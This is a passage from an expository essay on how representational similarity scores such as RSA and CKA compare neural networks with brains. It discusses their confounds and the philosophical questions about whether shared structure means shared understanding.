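If the small component encodes what the monkey is attending to, the model has lost that information completely and still has a CKA of 0.99. Cloos and colleagues optimised CKA and the rescaled angle score together and found that a high angle score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a much lower angle score.

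Cloos and colleagues did not require their synthetic data to support any task. A network that performs the monkeys' task has to encode which feature to attend to, so it can't reach a high score in quite the same way. The experiment is more relevant to training with a loss that includes a similarity score, such as BiCA's, because such training searches for high-scoring representations much as the experiment did.

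### Networks that rely on a single pixel

The choice of images can also produce a high score. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one convolutional network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on copies with a single added pixel whose location indicated the category. They chose the locations so that the distances between them closely matched the first network's distances between categories, with a correlation above 0.9. For example, if the first network represented cats and dogs similarly, the cat pixel was near the dog pixel.

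The second network classified images with the pixel perfectly and was close to chance on images without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Networks trained with pixels in unrelated locations also classified perfectly, but their RSA scores were much lower.

Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, using 3,200 images in eight categories and a patch of 5×5 pixels. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the RSA score of one trained on ordinary images. The main analysis used only the 28 average distances between pairs of categories, but the full set of images gave similar results.

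For human brain data, the pixels were placed by hand without consulting the recordings. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. This arrangement matched the RSA score of a normally trained network, while random locations gave lower scores.

The monkeys and people saw the original images, so their brains could not have used the pixels. The experiments show that a code for broad categories can score as well as one for the features of objects. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that published scores arise this way, but it is plausible because real categories differ in many features at once. Cats resemble dogs more than ships in shape, texture and colour, so a system that used only texture could produce much the same distances between them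 as one that used only shape. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a workshop paper on the same problem, also points out that high-scoring networks fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

The score can also change with the stimuli while both systems stay the same. Suppose one system encodes the position of a point on a plane and another encodes only its direction from the origin. Two clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1) are 9.9 apart and lie in different directions, so both systems separate them. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system cannot separate them. In a similar simulation, Dujmović and colleagues found a high correlation for the first pair of clusters and a low one for the second.

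### Easy features take up more of the variance

In the example with variances of 10 and 1, the neglected component was small by assumption. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which such a gap developed through training. A small network learned to output two independent features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can detect and a hard one that requires a more complex calculation. It output both perfectly, even for new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

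This bias distorts RSA. In a comparison using five networks for each combination of features, networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to those trained on just the easy one and very different from those trained on just the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features, which could not do the hard tasks at all.

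One cause is that networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another is that there can be several ways to compute a hard feature. Suppose two networks have to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on:

| Switches | Correct answer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only the first on | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
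| Only the second on | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Both on | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Suppose two networks always correctly report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Network 1 has units that detect "only the first" and "only the second", and it adds them to get the answer. Network 2 has units that detect "at least one" and "both", and it subtracts the second from the first. Their RSA correlation is −0.79, even though they always give the same answer. CCA gives a correlation of 1 for the answer, which both networks represent, and 0 for a second dimension that they don't share.

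Lampinen and colleagues mostly discuss small networks with artificial features. They report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, but whether brains have them is an open question. The high scores are accurate in that the networks do share the easy feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also share the other features.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

Researchers often use scores to decide which of several models is most like a brain. Cloos and colleagues compared two of the monkey datasets with recurrent networks of three architectures, each tested with three activation functions. The choice of measure changed which networks were most similar to the recordings and whether the networks did better than baselines made by modifying the recordings.

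*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) uses this kind of disagreement to argue philosophically that different measures match different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that RSA provides no way to decide which mechanisms matter for recognising objects. A researcher therefore needs a reason to prefer one measure before seeing the ranking.

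Measures also differ in whether they focus on nearby or distant items. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 language models in pairs, using a version of RSA that can be restricted to sentences that are close together in at least one model of the pair. For sentences from the web, the correlation was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered 20 per cent of the others, and 0.10 when it covered 0.5 per cent.

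The value of 0.10 reflects more agreement than it seems to. If two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close together in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. For very small neighbourhoods, this selection alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6. Wu and Khosla also tried weights that decrease gradually with distance in both models, which would give unrelated models a score of about zero. They found the same pattern, so agreement probably is weaker among similar sentences, but the drop from 0.53 to 0.10 is a poor measure of how much weaker.

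They then gave the original sentences to one model and altered versions to the other. Edits such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swaps such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly changed the correlation. The models may still encode who advised whom, but a high score on these sentences is no evidence that they do.

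In this study, Procrustes matching, linear regression and RSA mostly gave similar results about which changes mattered. The conclusions depended more on the choice of sentences than on the choice of measure, so using one measure on several sets of sentences would have been more informative than using three measures on one set.

### What a score implies about decodable information

Similarity scores nevertheless have a connection to what a system can do with its representations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several of them measure how similarly the same information can be read out of two systems. Give each stimulus a target value, such as 1 for animals and −1 for objects. For each system, find the weighted sum of its units that best reproduces the targets, with a penalty on large weights or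 large outputs. This gives two lists of outputs, $\hat z_X$ and $\hat z_Y$. Their similarity, averaged over many possible sets of targets, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat z_X^\top \hat z_Y]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\hat z_X^\top \hat z_X]\;\mathbb{E}[\hat z_Y^\top \hat z_Y]}}.$$

The average similarity between simple readouts from the two systems equals linear CKA if the penalty applies to the size of the readout weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if it applies to the size of the outputs. A high score on either measure therefore does mean that these readouts give similar results on average.

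The average covers targets that are uncorrelated across stimuli and have equal variance, so a task that groups dogs with lorries counts as much as one that separates animals from vehicles. In the example with variances of 10 and 1, the average is 0.99, but the two systems' outputs are unrelated for targets that follow the small component. The theory is therefore consistent with the results of Cloos and colleagues. Researchers who care about a particular task can use its targets instead of the average. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases.

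Procrustes matching gives a stronger guarantee. If the distance that remains after the best rotation is small, the average difference between readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only if the two systems differ in few dimensions. Suppose both are scaled so that the squared Procrustes distance can be at most 2, and the average squared difference between their readouts is 0.02. The squared Procrustes distance is then at most 0.2 if the systems differ in effectively two dimensions, but between 0.27 and 1 if the differences are spread over 50.

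These results concern linear readouts. Lampinen and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as an extreme case in which such readouts fail. It lets a computer carry out every step of a calculation correctly on encrypted data without decrypting them, even though no simple readout can recover the values it is working with.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, regardless of their geometry. The two switch networks are not similar by this definition, because network 1 doesn't distinguish "both off" from "both on" and network 2 doesn't distinguish one switch from the other. A code with one dimension stretched by 100 is still similar to the original, since the stretching can be undone. By itself, this definition doesn't account for how easily a later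 stage can use the information.

### Controls and what they miss

The noise ceiling is the limit that noise places on a score, and researchers often estimate it from how well one person's data predict another's. A score close to the ceiling does not prove that features are shared, since the network that relied on a single pixel also came close to it. Lampinen and colleagues add that differences between people are not necessarily noise. If two people compute the same thing in different ways, as the switch networks did, a model can reach the ceiling and still lack features that both people use.

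Held-out stimuli guard against overfitting, but not against a confound present throughout the collection, because the held-out part will contain it too. The pixel's influence became obvious only on images without it. Test images should therefore separate features that usually occur together, and Dujmović and colleagues recommend images for which competing models make different predictions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* addresses the related problem of extending conclusions to new people and new images by treating both participants and stimuli as random samples.

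Using several measures helps if they are insensitive to different properties. A high Procrustes score tends to imply a high CKA score, so adding CKA provides little new information. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that better measures alone can solve the problem of easy features. They found similar biases with cosine similarity and expect them to affect soft matching too. Counting every dimension equally would also count noise, because at most two dimensions of their small network's last layer affected its output.

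Scoring an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from the images and the architecture alone. Meaningless stimuli can also serve as a baseline. Wu and Khosla found a correlation of 0.31 between language models for lists of made-up words, so a similar score on real sentences could arise without similar representations of their meaning. Cloos and colleagues suggest optimising random data to reach the reported score and then testing what information the data contain.

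### Reading one reported score

Takahashi and colleagues' comparison of vision models with the THINGS embedding can serve as an example. CLIP models typically had an RSA correlation of about 0.5 with the embedding. The following checks help to interpret it:

1. Identify the human stand-in. Here it is the THINGS embedding, so the score concerns pooled judgments and not any one person.
2. Check whether the comparison involved fitting. RSA does not fit a map from the network to the human data, so it needs no held-out objects. A regression or CCA score would.
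3. Look for a baseline. Networks trained to predict labels scored about 0.4 on the same objects, so training with captions accounts for at most a small part of the 0.5. The study's three untrained networks show how much of it requires no training at all.
4. Estimate the ceiling. Researchers could fit the embedding separately to two halves of the human choices and correlate the resulting distances. If the correlation were 0.9, a score of 0.5 would leave a lot unexplained.
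5. Test a simpler explanation. Broad categories may account for most of the correlation, as Takahashi and colleagues suspected. Calculating RSA within each category would show whether any finer agreement remains.
6. Compare a measure with different blind spots. Here the unpaired matching serves this purpose. The best CLIP model's success in it is good evidence of some finer structure shared with human judgments, which an RSA score alone can't establish.
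7. Change the stimuli. Objects whose appearance and category conflict, such as a cake shaped like a car, would show whether the model still agrees with people when the usual cues point in different directions.
8. Limit the claim to what the evidence supports. For these 1,854 objects, distances in CLIP models correlate moderately with distances fitted to pooled human choices, and the best model's distances are detailed enough to identify about a quarter of the objects.

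## Whether similar structure amounts to shared understanding

Suppose a network's distances between objects match a person's, and careful checks have ruled out the problems described in the previous section. It's still unclear whether the two understand the same thing, because that could mean any of the following:

- Same relations: both place the dog near the cow and far from the car.
- Same reference: the state in the dog's position responds to dogs in both systems, and not to collars and leads in one of them.
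- Same use: both draw similar conclusions from that state and act on them, for example by expecting the dog to bark.

RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein matching compare only the relations.

### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in the late 1980s that relations are what matter for meaning. In his view, a network's activity at any moment is a point in a space, and two states have similar content if their points lie close together. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces, whose axes stand for features that affect how alike faces look, such as nose width.

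Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing concepts by position works only within a single space. To say that your concept and mine occupy the same position, we must already know that the axes mean the same thing for both of us, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. People's axes probably differ. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on an axis that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine how similar the two concepts are. Fodor and Lepore called this the collateral information problem, as *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* notes.

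Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the axes don't need to match if the distances between points do. They proposed correlating those distances, which is essentially the calculation neuroscientists later adopted as RSA. They tested the idea on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four formats, which stood for the senses of different species. Hidden-layer distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same format and above 0.8 across three of the formats.

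Those three formats were already related before training. Distances in two of them correlated at nearly 1, and distances in the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The fourth format gave only each sample's number in a list sorted by colour, and it was almost unrelated to the others. Networks that used it agreed less with the rest. In a second experiment, networks that used a variant of it correlated at only about 0.3 with networks that received light measurements, a drop Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Networks of different sizes agreed more closely when they used the same format, correlating at 0.93 on average.

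Fodor and Lepore answered that the measure compares the wrong spaces. The axes in Laakso and Cottrell's networks stand for units, while the axes in Churchland's face space stand for properties of faces. A further argument is therefore needed to show that similar patterns of activity have similar meanings. For example, swapping the output units for red and green in a colour network makes it label red samples green and green samples red. The hidden layer stays the same, so its distances still correlate perfectly with the original's.

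The measure also depends on the colour samples, which are outside both networks, to establish which points correspond. So although Laakso and Cottrell solved the problem of comparing spaces with different axes, they did not show that distances alone determine meaning.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar content can replace identical content in explanations of behaviour. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, but an animal needs to tell them apart. A high alignment score can also miss an important difference. The model with a CKA of 0.99 in the previous section had completely lost the smaller component of the recordings, which could be the one that represents the tiger.

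### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out, and Russell conceded, that any collection with enough members has any given structure under some relation. For example, we could assign three pebbles to the dog, the cow and the car, one each, and define the "distance" between two pebbles as the distance between their objects in a person's mind. The pebbles would then have the same structure as the objects have in that person's mind, but we would learn nothing about the pebbles except that there are three.

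The claim that a network contains some relation with the same structure as human concepts means only that the network has enough distinct states, because such a relation can be defined over any large enough set. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by choosing the relation in advance, such as the straight-line distance between activations. The comparison can then fail, just as the measured distances between three pebbles on a table usually won't match the distances between three of a person's concepts.

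The objection applies again when researchers fit a map before comparing two systems, because a flexible enough map can fit any human data. Testing the map on new images prevents this, because the relation then has to hold for images that weren't used to fit it.

Choosing one relation over another also requires a reason. A good reason to use distance is that the network itself treats nearby states alike, for example by applying what it learns about one dog to a similar dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly count a system's internal responses as representations insofar as they play that role in its behaviour.

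### The inverted spectrum

Muttenthaler and colleagues trace questions about differences in people's experience back to John Locke, who considered whether two people could experience colour differently and whether anyone could tell. In the inverted spectrum thought experiment, tomatoes give Anna the experience that grass gives Ben, and grass gives her the experience that tomatoes give him. They never notice the difference because both have learned to call tomatoes red.

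Similarity judgments can reveal some inversions. Suppose people judge colours by how different they look, and the experiences themselves have the same similarities for everyone. Anna's and Ben's judgments would then be:

| Pair | Ben | Anna, if inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato and lemon | 2 | 3 |
| Lemon and grass | 3 | 2 |
| Tomato and grass | 4 | 4 |

When the objects are paired by name, Anna's and Ben's judgments correlate at 0.5. A search that ignores the names finds a perfect match by pairing Anna's tomato with Ben's grass. If lemons looked equally different from tomatoes and grass, swapping the two would leave every judgment unchanged, and no search could detect the inversion.

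The study of 93 colours matched them correctly between groups of people with typical vision. This is evidence against a group-wide inversion that would change the pattern of ratings. It doesn't rule out inversion in a few individuals, who would barely affect an average over hundreds of people.

Anna's experiences could also differ from Ben's while preserving all the similarities. Ben's experience of grass might, for Anna, be more like the experience of lemons than it is for him. Whether this makes sense depends on what an experience is. If the look of red consists entirely of its relations to other colours, two people with the same relations have the same experiences, but if red also has a character of its own, their experiences could still differ. Both views predict the same ratings, so better matching cannot decide between them.

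A match in structure doesn't show that a system has any experience. GPT-4's ratings of hex codes matched people's colour ratings, but the model could have learned how people compare colours from what they write about them.

### What connects a structure to the world

Two systems can also have the same structure but refer to different things. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical from water. If we ignore the water in their bodies, a person there and their twin on Earth could have the same brain states and make the same similarity judgments, but they would mean different liquids by "water". Lloyd, in *Consciousness and Its Discontents*, uses cases like this to argue that what a state represents depends on its context, usually its causes, whereas conscious experience does not.

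Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a related problem for language models in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from statistical patterns alone. If one islander sends the other instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

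Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that shared structure could help the octopus. With a camera, the octopus could build a space of image representations and search for the transformation that best fits the islanders' words to that space. Once it had identified some words, it could use the same transformation to produce an image of a coconut without having seen one.

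Known pairs help with this kind of matching too. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Kaarina Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner matched two new words with two new images by comparing how the words and the images related to concepts it already knew. The learner was right about 80 per cent of the time when it knew about 21 concepts and about 90 per cent of the time when it knew 83. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

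In the octopus example, the first connection to the world comes through the camera, because real objects in front of it cause its image representations. The matching extends that connection to words. Ramidi and Scharp's own account of meaning also includes causes. Words such as "mountain" and "trail" appear together in text because people encounter mountains and trails together. A structural match can therefore help determine what a system's states refer to if something already connects one side to the world and no near-symmetry makes a wrong match equally good.

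### Teaching and learning from a few examples

One way to test whether similar representations lead to similar use is to have one system teach another. Suppose a teacher shows a student one bird and one fish, and the student classifies every other animal by whichever example is closer. The teacher and the student encode four animals as follows:

| | Robin | Penguin | Salmon | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
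| Teacher | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Student | 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The robin and the salmon work as examples in the teacher's own space, but a student shown these two calls the penguin a fish because it encodes the penguin close to the salmon. Showing the penguin instead of the robin would let the student classify all four animals correctly. A teacher who shared the student's representation would have noticed the problem, but so would one with a different representation who knew how the student encodes penguins.

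Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues studied this kind of teaching with machine teachers and both machine and human students. They found that students learned more when the teacher's representation was closer to their own, although the benefit depended on how large and varied the class was. In a varied class, one set of examples may not suit every student.

The relationship between alignment and performance is less simple for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a handful of examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who found that the relationship was U-shaped. Models that were either highly aligned or highly misaligned with people could learn from much less data than models in between.

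Information theory suggests how disagreement could be as useful as agreement. Suppose a person and a model both decide whether A is more like B or more like C, and each answer is equally common. If they agree on a share $a$ of these questions, the model's answer provides this many bits of information about the person's:

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

At 100 per cent agreement, the model's answer provides one bit, which determines the person's answer, while at 50 per cent it provides nothing. At 10 per cent it provides 0.53 bits, the same as at 90 per cent, because reversing the model's answer gives the person's answer 90 per cent of the time. The misaligned models may have succeeded for a different reason, however, such as having useful features that people lack.

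Good few-shot performance is poor evidence that a model represents things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite other work showing that object-recognition models that perform better often agree less with human similarity judgments.

### Changing one psychological dimension

A correlation between a brain and a network doesn't show that either uses the shared feature. A more demanding test is to change the feature and check whether the expected effects follow. Rothermel, Daftarian and colleagues (2024), in *On the cognitive alignment between humans and machines*, attempted this with emotional valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an image is). They used fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed over 9,000 images, and compared them with the latent space of a VDVAE, a network that encodes images and can generate new ones.

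The latent space and the brain responses correlated at about 0.4 across all four people. Rothermel and colleagues then altered psychologically relevant dimensions in the network's representations and in the fMRI data. They report that the effects were highly consistent between the network and the brain data, and across people. A linear map between the two systems did at least as well as nonlinear maps with terms up to the fifth power. The relationship may be close to linear, or the recordings may be too noisy for the extra terms to help.

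The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems if the fitted linear map is used to translate changes in one system into changes in the other. Suppose the map predicts a network's valence score by multiplying the brain's score by 0.4. Raising the brain's score by 1 then raises the predicted network score by 0.4 for every image. This happens because the map is linear, even if it predicts the scores of individual images poorly.

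Changing the numbers in an fMRI dataset does not change anything in a person's brain. A stronger test would be to generate images from the altered latent representations, show them to new participants, and measure whether their feelings and brain responses change as predicted. The generated images would have to keep the same objects, because changing a puppy to a snake would alter much more than valence. Rothermel and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "universal cognitive alignment", but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one psychological property and four people.

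### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, images and texts are like the shadows, and models recover more of the world behind them as the models improve.

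Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so the range of possible representations narrows as models become more general. Larger models are also more likely to find a shared solution, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Their formal argument uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

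$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

Suppose mountains and trails each appear in 10 per cent of scenes. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1 per cent. If they appear together in 5 per cent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. Suppose also that photographs and text both record every event without losing any information. The same events then occur together in both, so both have the same table of PMI values. Some common training methods make the dot products between representations approximate this table. With unlimited data and large enough networks, the representations of an image model and a text model trained this way would differ only by a rotation.

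Real photographs and texts lose information. A photograph doesn't record a smell, and a caption leaves out most of what the photograph shows. The argument therefore explains why models might share some structure, but it doesn't predict that their representations will become identical.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that shared structure exists and survey a wide range of evidence for it. In one study, a solver matched image classes to words without paired data and reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other results are much weaker, such as the correlations of about 0.06 and 0.09 between two language models' word representations and EEG recordings of brain responses to stories. EEG recordings are noisy, so the true agreement may be higher, but correlations this small can't establish a common geometry.

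*Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested whether the agreement between vision and language models extends to finer distinctions. It used pairs of generated images from which people had chosen the one that better fitted a caption. In all eight model pairs tested, the representations of captions and preferred images predicted each other better than those of captions and rejected images. Averaging the representations of several captions of the same image, or of several images generated from the same caption, improved the predictions further.

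He and colleagues suggest that averaging extracts a more universal core of meaning. But averaging also increases correlations simply by removing noise. Suppose each caption's representation consists of a part that reflects the image and an unrelated part with the same variance. A single caption then correlates at 0.71 with the image, and the average of five correlates at 0.91, although neither model has changed. The preference result also has a simple explanation. People will like an image less if it leaves out something the caption mentions, and the caption will predict that image's representation less well.

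Ramidi and Scharp object mainly to the idea that the shared structure reveals fundamental reality. The word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and images of dragons are arranged similarly, even though dragons don't exist. Other concepts depend on the observer. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models could represent "hot" and "cold" similarly without capturing anything fundamental about water.

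These objections are stronger against a literal reading of the name "Platonic" than against the statistical claim. Huh and colleagues can say that their models learn regularities in the world without claiming that every word refers to something fundamental. But the dragon example counts against their formal proof, because stories about dragons are not records of events involving dragons.

Ramidi and Scharp's alternative is also based on co-occurrence. They think texts and images share structure because people made both, and the patterns in them reflect how people experience the world. For example, cameras record the wavelengths humans see, and audio equipment covers the frequencies humans hear. If this explanation is right, agreement between a person and a network is real but unsurprising, since the network learned from human records. It wouldn't independently confirm that both have discovered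 the same facts about the world.

Some of the structure could also come from how the networks are trained. Many learn by pulling matching examples together and spreading the rest over a sphere, which may make their representations easier to align regardless of the data. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training separate models on images, sounds and text from a simulated world whose underlying factors are known. Researchers could then check whether the models recover those factors or only agree with each other. Comparisons with other animals would help separate human influences from more general ones, although all such data would still come from Earth.

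### Shared concepts and different values

Like the doctor and the poisoner in the first section, two systems can share concepts but have different goals. Suppose two hospital planners encode treatments by the health they produce and their cost. Treatment A scores 10 for health and 8 for cost, and treatment B scores 6 and 2. One planner subtracts half the cost from the health benefit and prefers A, by 6 to 5. The other subtracts the full cost and prefers B, by 4 to 2. Their representations are identical, so the W2 distance between them is zero, and an RSA or CCA score would be perfect over any larger set of treatments encoded this way.

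Adding values to the representations would not remove the problem, because a system can represent what people find pleasant or distressing without tending to act in their interest. If the valence dimension in the VDVAE study works as Rothermel and colleagues claim, it could help someone generate either comforting or upsetting images.

Shared concepts can still make it easier to tell a system what to do. An instruction to protect animals will fail for lizards if the system groups them with plants, as one image classifier did before it was trained on human-like similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a system's existing representations limit what it will learn to output, but that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs.

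Making AI representations more human-like could create two problems. First, people may find it harder to tell whether a person or a model produced something, since unusual errors are one clue that it came from a model. Second, a model that resembles one group of people may serve others badly. A network trained on the average colour ratings of people with typical vision would learn that red and green look very different. It might then design a chart with red and green lines that some people with colour blindness could not tell apart, even though the network scored highly on alignment with "human" perception.
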